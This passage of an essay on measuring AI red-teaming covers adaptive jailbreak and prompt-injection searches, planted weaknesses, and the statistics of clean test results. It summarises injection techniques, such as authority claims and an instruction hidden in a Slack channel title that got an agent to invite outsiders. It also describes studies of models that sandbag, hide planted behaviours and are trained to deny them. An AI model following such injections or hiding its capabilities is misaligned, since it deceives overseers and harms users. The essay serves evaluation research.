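Franco's later tests of Fable 5.1 support this explanation. Single-message persuasion succeeded on 7.63% of requests, almost as many as the 8.75% for tree search. A static test set differs from an adaptive search in at least three ways: its attacks are older, they aren't tailored to the request, and they don't change after a refusal. Success rates alone don't show which of these differences matters most.

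Fable 5.1's results also show how hard it is to repeat an adaptive test. Franco replaced the attacking model between the two rounds because a stronger one had become available. Some of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could therefore be due to a better attacker, though he doubts this explains all of it. A static test would have used the same prompts in both rounds.

The measured success rates also depended on the judges. The original abstract of *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* reported success rates for the strongest search of 11.5% against Opus 4.8 and 6.1% against Fable 5, based on a majority vote of three judges. Franco later switched to a stricter panel of five, which lowered the rates to 8.5% and 5.0%. Among the new judges, the strictest accepted 20% of the apparent successes as harmful and the most lenient accepted 66.5%.

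An adaptive search depends on its scorer much more than a static test does. A poor scorer in a static test miscounts the successes, but testers can correct this by judging the answers again. In an adaptive search, the scorer also determines which attacks the program develops, so a poor scorer may cause the program to abandon an attack that was about to work. In Franco's study, the panel saw only answers that the scorer had flagged. It could reject false successes but could not find real ones that the scorer had missed, so the true success rates may be higher than those reported.

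An overall rate can also hide large differences between categories. Tree search got harmful answers from Fable 5 on 0.6% of cybersecurity requests, but on 10.2% of child safety requests. A red team that searched thoroughly but only in cybersecurity would have concluded that the model was nearly impossible to jailbreak.

### When tests leave out the weakest class

Adaptive search doesn't remove the need for coverage, because one technique that works is enough for an attacker. In *AUTOPI*, published in November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis express this as an inequality. Let *C* be the set of all classes of attack and *S* the classes that an evaluation includes. For each class *c*, let *R*(*c*) be the share of scenarios in which the target survives the best attacker who uses only that class. Then

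smallest *R*(*c*) among the classes in *S* ≥ smallest *R*(*c*) among the classes in *C*

When a model is rated by its lowest score across classes, testing only some classes can't make it look weaker than testing all of them would. It makes the model look stronger unless the tested classes include the one where it scores lowest.

Suppose the library's chatbot has three weaknesses. The best requests framed as fiction reveal the endings of 20 of the 200 novels, the best attempts at persuasion reveal 30, and the best questions in foreign languages reveal 80, so the survival rates are 90%, 85% and 60%. A red team that tests only fiction and persuasion, however cleverly, will report that the chatbot survives in at least 85% of cases, even though the rate for foreign-language questions is 60%.

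Even 60% overstates the survival rate against an attacker who can use all three classes. If each class works on different novels, the attacker can learn 20 + 30 + 80 = 130 endings, and the survival rate is 35%.

The inequality assumes the best possible attack within each class, which no real search is guaranteed to find. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from Google's testing of Gemini 3.8 Flash. A general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario failed in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only turn injection, in which the planted text imitates a new turn in the conversation, it failed in only 36%.

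The general attacker broke 40% of the scenarios, and the attacker restricted to turn injection broke 64%. The general attacker could probably use turn injection too, so it could have done at least as well, but it probably used too many of its attempts on other techniques. In at least 24 of every 100 scenarios, the narrower search found a weakness that the general one missed. A report that said only that the model withstood the general attacker in 60% of scenarios would have been accurate about that search but much too optimistic about the model.

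### More successes, fewer techniques

An attack program that is rewarded for every success may succeed more often while trying fewer kinds of attack, because repeating what worked last time is likely to earn another reward. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI's attack model GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defending model.

Their own program, AutoPI, is meant to avoid this. For each scenario, it writes one injection for every sub-technique in their taxonomy, PIAtlas, then rewrites the failures up to three times using feedback from a judge. They compared this sweep with rival programs on AgentDojo, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They also ran AutoPI in a second mode, in which it just kept rewriting AgentDojo's default attack. The table shows the share of scenarios that each adaptive attacker broke using no more compute,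 training included, than AutoPI's full sweep. It also includes the single default attack for comparison.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's default attack, used once | 10.4% | 5 |
| AutoPI, sweeping the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |
| PIMiner, which learns a library of strategies | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the default attack | 68.2% | 20 |
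| Climbing the Hill, which trains an attacking model | 84.1% | 21 |

The adaptive attacker with the lowest success rate succeeded with the largest number of techniques. Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as the sweep, but more than 99% of its successful injections contained a claim of authority. A developer who trained a model only on those attacks might teach it to resist claims of authority but few other techniques.

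AutoPI has an advantage because it builds its attacks from the same taxonomy that measures their variety. Damianakis and Psounis tried to correct for this by labelling every attack from its text alone, without using the technique AutoPI had intended. When they compared 98 successful attacks from each program, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On a separate measure of variety that doesn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner did as well or better across all scenarios combined, although AutoPI led in the scenarios that the default attack hadn't already broken. AutoPI probably does find more varied attacks, but 31 against 22 overstates the difference.

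The sweep also missed three techniques that worked for at least one rival program. Together, AutoPI's sweep and three rival programs succeeded with all 34 techniques, although one rival, AutoDojo, ran on only part of the benchmark. The model was therefore vulnerable to every technique on the list, which no single program had shown.

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conflict between success and variety. The program it describes, also called ASPIRE, searches for ways to attack an agent through emails, calendars, files and other material. Each distinct combination of a harmful outcome, a method and a place to plant a malicious instruction counts as one vulnerability. In one case, the program put the instruction in the title of an otherwise empty Slack channel, and the agent invited outsiders into the workspace.

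ASPIRE has an "Explore" component that proposes untested combinations and an "Exploit" component that repeats and extends promising ones. The researchers ran each component alone and then both together:

| Search | Tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploit had a higher success rate than Explore, but Explore found more than three times as many vulnerabilities. The count depends on how finely the researchers divided the combinations, so the 81 may include many versions of the same weakness. Even so, Exploit's higher success rate would have been a poor reason to stop exploring.

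Which defence is best can also depend on which of the two measures is used. With no extra defence, 52.4% of ASPIRE's tests succeeded. The defence PI-Guard reduced this to 42.0%, and another, MELON, only to 51.0%. But Damianakis and Psounis point out that MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PI-Guard only 12.5%. None of the three defences tested reduced the number of methods that worked.

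He, Mitra and colleagues also ran existing adaptive programs that revise only the wording of an injection. These had high success rates against older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but at most 0.7% against the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 52.4% for ASPIRE. The comparison is somewhat unfair because ASPIRE could choose the harmful outcome and write the user's innocent request, while the other programs were given fixed tasks. But it shows that an adaptive test can produce a reassuring result because it adapts only one part of the attack.

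That makes one of AutoPI's results hard to interpret. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, AutoPI's sweep broke only 6 of 97 scenarios. The default attack alone had broken 4, and none of the rival programs broke more than 5. Haiku 5.5 may well be much more robust than the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. But AutoPI's attacks came from a mid-sized open model, and the benchmark fixed both the attacker's goal and where the injection appeared. A stronger attacker, or one free to change both as ASPIRE does, might have broken many more scenarios.

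Some developers now treat coverage and resistance to attack as separate questions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on "Coverage Evaluations" and "Adversarial Robustness". According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google rewards its automated attacker for finding new ways to manipulate the model rather than new wordings.

### Do adaptive tests favour the attacker too much?

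Critics can reasonably object that adaptive tests give attackers knowledge and opportunities that few of them have in practice. Damianakis and Psounis call their set-up "deliberately permissive" and state that their success rates are not estimates of real-world risk. AutoPI has access to the user's request to the agent and the result of each attempt. It can make up to 529 attempts per scenario when it sweeps the taxonomy, and up to 601 when it rewrites the default attack. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page usually knows much less, and every failed attempt gives the defender a chance to notice.

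Nasr and colleagues defend such assumptions with the 1883 principle that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows how it works. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computing power it would take to beat. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break within 24 hours isn't secure in the sense that good encryption is.

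This is a convincing reply to the claim that a defence is robust, but less so to a developer who claims only to make attacks slow and laborious, which is how OpenAI described its aim for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The main results are then the number of attempts and the cost. A test with no limit on either shows little about whether the developer has succeeded, unless the testers also record how the success rate rose with each additional attempt.

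An adaptive attacker can defeat a defence even with few attempts. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) allowed the attacker at most ten rounds per web page. The attacker could rewrite a misleading pop-up after seeing how the defended agent responded. It knew how the defence worked but had no access to the model's weights. Across 21 combinations of agent and defence, it got the agent to complete a harmful action, such as downloading a malicious file, about 92% of the time.

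Repeated attempts alone could produce such a rate, since ten independent tries with a 22% chance each would also succeed at least once about 92% of the time. A fair test of whether adapting helps would therefore give a non-adaptive attacker ten varied tries too. Each attempt in an adaptive search also depends on the earlier ones, so the attempts are not statistically independent tests of the model.

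For the defender, it may not matter whether the attacker learned or was just persistent. Zhang and colleagues found that pages that succeeded against one agent also worked against others without further search. An attacker can therefore practise on their own copy of an agent, where nobody is watching for failed attempts, and show the victim only the finished page.

AutoPI's comparison provides direct evidence of how much practice helps. Climbing the Hill had trained its attacking model on a related benchmark, against other targets. With one attempt per scenario, the model broke 42.6% of the scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, about four times as many as AgentDojo's default attack. It still knew the user's task, which a real attacker might not.

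## Planting known weaknesses to test the testers

AutoPI broke only 6 of 97 scenarios with Claude Haiku 5.5, which may mean that the model is robust or that the attacks were too weak. Testers can investigate this by planting weaknesses in a system, running the same search on it and counting how many the search finds. Software testers have checked their tests in a similar way since the 1970s.

### Mutation testing

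An early description of the method, mutation testing, came from DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. It measures how good a set of tests is by running it on faulty versions of a program:

1. Make many copies of the program, each with one small change, such as "and" replaced by "or". Each copy is a mutant.
2. Run the tests on the original program and on every mutant.
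3. Count a mutant as detected if at least one test gives a different result for it than for the original.
4. Leave out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original whatever the input, because no test could detect them.

The mutation score, as Zhu, Hall and May define it in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, is then

mutation score = mutants detected / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

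Suppose the programmer has corrected the library's renewal function, so that the condition now reads "(good_record or staff) and not reserved". She still has the two tests that gave 100% branch coverage. One borrower has a good record and wants a book that nobody has reserved, and the other has a bad record and wants a reserved book. Neither works for the library. She makes six mutants:

| Change | Do the two tests detect it? |
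|---|---|
| "or" becomes "and" | Yes |
| "not" disappears | Yes |
| 21 days becomes 20 | Yes |
| "and" becomes "or" | No |
| "staff" becomes "false" | No |
| "days = 21" becomes "days = days + 21" | No, because "days" is always 0 at that point |

The last mutant is equivalent, so the mutation score is 3 / (6 − 1) = 60%, although branch coverage is 100%. The fourth mutant is the function's original bug. To detect it, the programmer needs a test in which a borrower with a good record wants a reserved book. A test in which a staff member with a bad record wants an unreserved book detects the fifth. Adding these two tests raises the score to 100%.

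Equivalent mutants are much harder to recognise in a large program. According to *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, no general method can identify them all, so a mutation score is often approximate.

The chapter also contains an accidental example of another problem. It describes mutants of a small program that one author used regularly and believed to be correct. One mutant survived a test that should have detected it, which revealed that the original program had a bug and gave the same wrong answer.

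### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Mutation testing depends on two assumptions. One is the competent-programmer assumption. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, assume that a competent programmer who understands the task will write a program at least close to correct. This implies that real faults are often small, like mutants.

The other assumption, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward called the coupling effect, is that tests that uncover simple errors are also good at uncovering much more complex ones. This is plausible because a complex mistake is equivalent to several small ones. A test that reveals one of them will often reveal the whole mistake, unless another part hides the effect.

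Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked the coupling effect on 357 real faults from five Java programs. When developers fix a bug, they usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. The researchers compared each set of tests with and without this improvement. They counted a fault as coupled to mutants if the improved tests also detected more mutants.

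This was true of 73% of the faults. The researchers examined the other 95 by hand and concluded that better rules for making mutants would help with 32 of them, but they saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63. In 37 of those 63, the algorithm itself was wrong, and the developers had to modify or rewrite it. These faults are like the library programmer's forgotten renewal limit, because no small change to her program produces a mutant with a faulty renewal limit.

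Just and colleagues also found that the mutation score was a better guide than statement coverage to whether a set of tests would find a real fault. But they did not compare sets of the same size.

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) measured the correlation between a test set's mutation score and its detection of real faults, using 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults in C programs. When the test sets varied in size, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among sets of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

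Chen and colleagues make the same objection to this comparison as to the similar one for code coverage. With sets containing a tenth of the available tests, even a perfect measure would have had a correlation below 0.1 for 15% of the Java faults, so the low correlations are poor evidence that mutants are useless.

Papadakis and colleagues did not conclude that mutation scores were useless either. They also compared the top tenth of test sets by mutation score with all sets of the same size. The high-scoring sets were significantly more likely to find the real fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults.

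The correlations may also be low because most mutants are poor imitations of any particular fault. Papadakis and colleagues found that usually at least one mutant behaved very much like the real fault, but fewer than 1% of mutants did. The rest mostly added noise to the score. Anyone who plants weaknesses should therefore prioritize realism over quantity.

### Planting weaknesses in an AI product

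The competent-programmer assumption doesn't apply to a language model, because nobody wrote its weights by hand and no correct version differs from it by only a small coding mistake. But a developer can plant weaknesses in a private copy of a product and see whether a red team finds them.

The simplest way to plant a weakness is to switch off one safeguard. For example, the library could disable the classifier that screens answers about borrowing records, only for answers in Welsh. This checks whether the testers notice a gap in one language.

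A developer can also restore a weakness that it has already repaired. For example, OpenAI could run its automated attack programs on a version of GPT-5.6 without the repairs for UK AISI's jailbreaks, and give the programs no information about those jailbreaks. If 700,000 GPU hours of searching didn't find anything similar, a later search that found nothing would be much less reassuring.

The third option is to train a hidden flaw into the model. For example, the library's chatbot might reveal how a novel ends only if the reader mentions a school essay. Training in a flaw takes more work, but the developer can choose how well to hide it.

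In each case, the developer should first confirm that the planted weakness exists. A known attack should work on the altered copy and fail on the ordinary one. If the model itself refuses every request for borrowing records in Welsh, switching off the classifier may change nothing. The altered copy would then be like an equivalent mutant in software testing, a changed program that behaves the same as the original. If the attack also works on the ordinary copy, the safeguard was already failing and the developer has found a real weakness.

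The testers shouldn't know what the weakness is or which copy contains it. Ideally, they shouldn't even know that anyone has planted one, because people search differently when they are sure there is something to find. Some copies should be unaltered, and someone outside the red team should plant the weakness.

A laboratory that tests drinking water for bacteria can check its method by also testing a sample to which someone has added bacteria, called a positive control. If the test misses those bacteria, its negative results for other samples are weak evidence that the water is clean. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) proposes the same check for red-teaming, which means running the procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability and reporting how often the procedure succeeds. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost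 never publish this rate.

Some published results come close to a test with planted weaknesses. Anthropic's automated attacker had a 73% success rate against Opus 4.7, which makes its 5% rate against Fable 5 much better evidence than it would be on its own. But the weaknesses that are easy to exploit in Opus 4.7 may not resemble the ones that remain in Fable 5.

Kaur adds that testers need to know how often the procedure flags an acceptable model, and uses the two rates to calculate how much evidence a failed search provides. Even a good positive control can mislead if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves better. The procedure may then find a weakness in the control but miss the same weakness in the real target.

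### How often auditors found planted behaviour

Two recent exercises measured how well auditors could find planted flaws. The flaws were hidden behaviours rather than missing safeguards, so the success rates don't apply directly to a search for jailbreaks, but they show how much detection can vary.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) planted deliberate underperformance in models. A sandbagging model hides what it can do, which might lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. One team, which included researchers from UK AISI and two other organisations, prepared five models. Two performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless. The team also gave some models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

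A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. In the first phase, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. After 160 person-hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. In the second phase, they could also train the models on a few correct answers. After another 80 hours, they had found the sandbagging model they had missed, but their total of two correct classifications was still below the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

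In the first phase, the team caught one of two sandbagging models, a detection score of 50%, but it also made three false accusations. An auditor who accuses every model would score 100% on detection, so this kind of test needs unaltered models to expose false accusations. Unaltered models matter less in a search for jailbreaks, because testers can confirm that a jailbreak works by trying it.

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models and one team are too few for a reliable success rate. Mostly the same methods, reading transcripts and trying prompts, had worked fairly well in an easier practice round with simpler models and 40 person-hours, although one sandbagging model went undetected. The methods failed when the other team made a serious effort to defeat them.

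In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a much larger collection of 56 models. They took 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into a model in four ways. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It knew that each model had a planted behaviour. After its investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools:

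| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a tool that writes varied openings of texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

More access didn't always help. The tool meant to make models honest often led them to confess to faults they didn't have, which sent agents after false leads. Agents also neglected useful tools. One tool had the model continue raw text from an opening the agent had to write, and in two-thirds of the runs where it was available, the agent never tried it. A newer, more capable agent would probably handle both problems better.

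The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest kind of model, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with the hardest kind, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The researchers used the same list of 14 behaviours for both.

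Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. The chat-only agent would have scored 94% on a test that planted only the concern for animal welfare, and 27% on one that planted only deference.

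### Estimating how many weaknesses remain

Planted faults can also give an estimate of how many natural ones the testers have missed. Software engineers call this error seeding and usually credit it to Harlan Mills, who worked at IBM. The method assumes that testers find the same share of natural faults as of planted ones:

planted faults found / all planted faults = natural faults found / all natural faults

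Suppose the library plants 20 weaknesses in its chatbot. The testers find 14 of them, along with 35 natural weaknesses that nobody planted. They have found 14 / 20 = 70% of the planted weaknesses. If they have also found 70% of the natural ones, the total number of natural weaknesses is

35 / 0.7 = 50

and 50 − 35 = 15 are still undiscovered.

Even if the planted weaknesses are perfectly typical, 20 is too few for a precise estimate. A team that finds 14 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46% to 88% (a 95% confidence interval). The total number of natural weaknesses could then be as low as 40 or as high as 77, which leaves between 5 and 42 to find.

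It is also hard to plant weaknesses that are typical of natural ones. *Fault-Based Testing* explains the problem with a lake that contains two kinds of fish, chub and trout. Biologists tag 1,000 chub and release them. Fishermen later catch 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub, so the lake should contain about 6,000 untagged chub. The tagged chub are a reliable guide to the number of trout only if trout are as easy to catch as chub. In this analogy, the chub stand for planted faults and the trout for natural ones.

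The table shows how the library's estimate changes if natural weaknesses are easier or harder to find than planted ones. In every row, the testers found 14 of 20 planted weaknesses and 35 natural ones.

| Share of natural weaknesses found | Natural total | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 40 | 5 |
| 70%, the same as for planted ones | 50 | 15 |
| 50% | 70 | 35 |
| 35% | 100 | 65 |
| 10% | 350 | 315 |

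If planted weaknesses are twice as easy to find as natural ones, the true total is twice the estimate, and the testers' results won't show the error. The number still undiscovered is more than four times the estimate, 65 instead of 15.

Papadakis and colleagues cite a study in which hand-planted faults were much harder to detect than real ones. With AI products, though, there are good reasons to expect planted faults to be easier to find. Someone has already found a restored weakness once, so it is unlikely to be among the hardest. Switching off a whole safeguard usually creates a much larger weakness than one that occurs naturally. A trained-in flaw can be harder to find, but the AuditBench results suggest that the detection rate can more than double or halve depending on how the developer trains it.

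The estimate also depends on how testers count natural weaknesses. If the 35 natural weaknesses include 20 versions of the same fictional wrapping, a stricter tester might count only 16, and the estimated total would fall from 50 to about 23. Testers need to count planted and natural weaknesses the same way. Comparing the findings of two teams that search independently avoids planting anything, but the teams still have to agree on what counts as the same weakness.

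*Fault-Based Testing* advises against trusting such estimates too much, but considers a prediction with known flaws better than a guess. That seems right for red-teaming too, as long as the developer publishes the counts and describes what it planted. A claim such as "about 15 weaknesses remain" would be far too precise.

### What a detection score adds to coverage

A red team can test all ten of a product's languages and still be poor at finding weaknesses in most of them, because coverage measures only where the testers looked. A detection score measures how often they find a weakness that is there. If the developer plants one weakness in each language and the team finds three, the reader knows that "100% of languages tested" describes a fairly weak search.

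The score is much more useful if the developer reports it separately for each attack family. Suppose the library's 20 planted weaknesses consist of five from each of four families:

| Family | Planted weaknesses found | Natural weaknesses found | Estimated natural total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 5 of 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Persuasion | 5 of 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Foreign languages | 4 of 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Instructions hidden in reviews | 0 of 5 | 0 | Unknown |

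The team still found 14 of the 20 planted weaknesses and 35 natural ones, which gave an estimate of 15 undiscovered weaknesses. The results for each family suggest that the first three contain only about two more, although five planted weaknesses per family are too few to be sure. The team apparently can't find hidden instructions at all, so finding no natural weaknesses of that kind isn't evidence that none exist. The developer should give the team better tools or hire people who know that kind of attack.

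Without the planted hidden instructions in the last row, the team would have found 14 of 15 planted weaknesses, and its score would have risen from 70% to 93%. The error-seeding estimate would have been 35 × 15 / 14 = 37.5 natural weaknesses, leaving two or three to find. Both figures would look better because the test left out the family in which the team was weakest.

The formula can't correct for this, because it only scales up the number of natural weaknesses the testers found. A family in which they found nothing adds nothing to the estimate, whether they searched it thoroughly or never thought of it. The people who plant weaknesses and the testers may also have read the same papers and work from the same list of attacks. They will then tend to overlook the same families, so a high score partly measures how similarly they think.

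A developer can reduce this problem by asking outsiders to plant the weaknesses and by including weaknesses to recent attacks that its red team hasn't studied. But nobody can plant a weakness to a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. A red team that found every planted weakness in 2022, for example, would probably not have been tested on instructions hidden in web pages.

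## What finding no failures proves

Suppose the library has some reason to trust its red team because the team found most of the planted weaknesses. The team then sends the ordinary chatbot 200 questions designed to extract the ending of a novel, and none of them works. This result limits how often the chatbot could reveal an ending, at least in response to questions like these, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot never does.

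### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that one question succeeds. If the questions are independent, meaning that success with one makes success with another no more or less likely, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

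(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

When *n* tests find no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. For the library's 200 questions, the bound is 1.5%. If more than 1.5% of such questions caused failures, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be less than 5%.

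AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses all of them, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of 3/520 = 0.58%. The exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/520), gives 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. To halve the bound, testers need twice as many tests with no failures.

Doctors have discussed the rule since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The formula includes only the number of patients. Researchers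 who never asked their 10,000 patients about headaches could report none and claim a bound of 0.03%. Likewise, if the program that judges a chatbot's answers recognises only half of the harmful ones, the true bound for 520 prompts is about 1.1%, twice the calculated one.

The probability that the true rate lies below the bound also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, use the example of a new dye for medical scans. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one has reacted. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old dye's rate. But if doctors had expected the two dyes to be about equally safe, and had been 95% sure that the new one's rate was below 0.75%,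 the results should make them 95% sure that it is below 0.11%.

UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6, so a single test that finds none in a similar model should not convince a reader that none exist.

### Similar prompts count for less

Prompts on a test list are often variations on each other. If a chatbot refuses to name the murderer when a tester asks for a sequel, it will probably also refuse when she asks for a sequel in slightly different words, so the second refusal adds little information. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If the prompts come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between results in the same group is *ρ*, then

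design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

effective sample size = number of tests / design effect

The correlation is 0 if results within a group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if they are always the same. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts, or 2,400 in all. The correlation was 0.258, so the design effect was 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.90, and the 2,400 responses were worth only about 407 independent ones. If this had been a safety test with no failures, the bound would have risen from about 0.13% to about 0.74%. (Using the effective sample size in the rule of three is only an approximation, as Kaur warns, but similar prompts always make the bound weaker.)

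The effect can be much larger. For *BioDisclose*, a test of whether models reveal dangerous biological information, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) wrote 24 scenarios and phrased each in 20 ways, for a total of 480 prompts. They treat the scenarios as the independent units when calculating uncertainty. None of the five systems they tested came close to refusing all 480 prompts, but if one had, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been 0.6% counting prompts and 12% counting scenarios.

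A run with no failures also gives no information about the correlation, because when every result is the same, nobody can tell whether failures would have come in clusters. Testers have to estimate the correlation from other results, such as those of an earlier model that failed more often. It varies widely between tests. It was about 0.9 in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of questions about industrial maintenance, and typically about 0.03 in a well-known set of programming tasks.

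The programming figure comes from *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026). Qiu also tested whether borrowing the correlation works, using school mathematics problems generated from templates. Problems from the same template differ only in details. When he drew 100 problems from 10 templates and treated them as independent, the 95% confidence intervals contained the model's true score only 51% of the time. Widening the intervals using a correlation estimated from other questions raised this to at least 93%.

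This is encouraging, but Qiu's main results concern how often a model answers correctly on a single attempt. When he measured whether any of 16 attempts succeeded, the estimated correlation was much less stable and the corrected intervals were still too narrow. Jailbreaks that succeed very rarely would probably make these problems worse, because an earlier test may contain too few successes to show how they cluster.

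### How much a clean result should change a reader's mind

A regulator deciding whether to allow a release may care less about the upper bound than about which of two descriptions of the model is more likely. In July 2026, Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, worked out how much a clean result helps with this. She compares an unsafe model, which gives harmful answers at rate *p*, with a safer one that does so half as often. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result from the unsafe model divided by the chance of one from the safer model:

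likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]^*n*

A ratio of 1 means the result isn't evidence either way. With 520 prompts, the unsafe model, which has a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, has a 59% chance of a clean result and the safer one has a 77% chance, so the ratio is 0.77. A reader multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. If she starts at 50%, her probability that the model is unsafe falls only to 44%.

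| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes all 520 prompts | Belief that the model is unsafe after a clean result, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 7% | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 44% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 49% | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | Just under 50% | 460,514 |

An ordinary benchmark is large enough to be useful at a failure rate of 1 in 100. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, less than half the number needed at 1 in 1,000 and about a twentieth of the number needed at 1 in 10,000. She concludes that for harms much rarer than 1 in 10,000, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

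These harm rates are assumptions. Kaur took them from the few published estimates, and she doesn't claim to know the rate for any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. Her table of prompt numbers therefore indicates what a test could show if the harm rate were a given value.

The choice of a safer model with half the harm rate is also somewhat arbitrary, but it matters less. Even if the safer model never gave a harmful answer, cutting the odds tenfold at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 2,300 clean prompts instead of 4,602. Benchmarks would still be far too small for the rarest harms.

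Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1 in 100 for the unsafe model, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful answer. Both results favour the safer model in this case, because the unsafe model should fail about five times and the safer one two or three times. This reasoning suits harms that a developer can tolerate at a low rate, but if one harmful answer would be a disaster, a single reproducible failure matters far more than 519 refusals.

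### Why a high success rate isn't enough

The same calculation works for people and programs that adapt their attacks. Let *u* be the chance that a red-teaming procedure succeeds against an unsafe model, and *s* the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves the odds. If the procedure finds nothing, the evidence from one trial is

bits = |log₂[(1 − *u*) / (1 − *s*)]|

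If a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean trial is one ninth as likely for an unsafe model as for an acceptable one (0.1 / 0.9). One such trial therefore cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

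Suppose the procedure still succeeds against 90% of unsafe models, but also against 85% of acceptable ones. Its scoring program might score plot summaries as spoilers, or the testers might count weaknesses too trivial to delay a release. One clean trial then provides only 0.58 bits of evidence, and five provide 2.92, less than one clean trial of the better procedure. If both rates were 90%, a clean result would provide no evidence.

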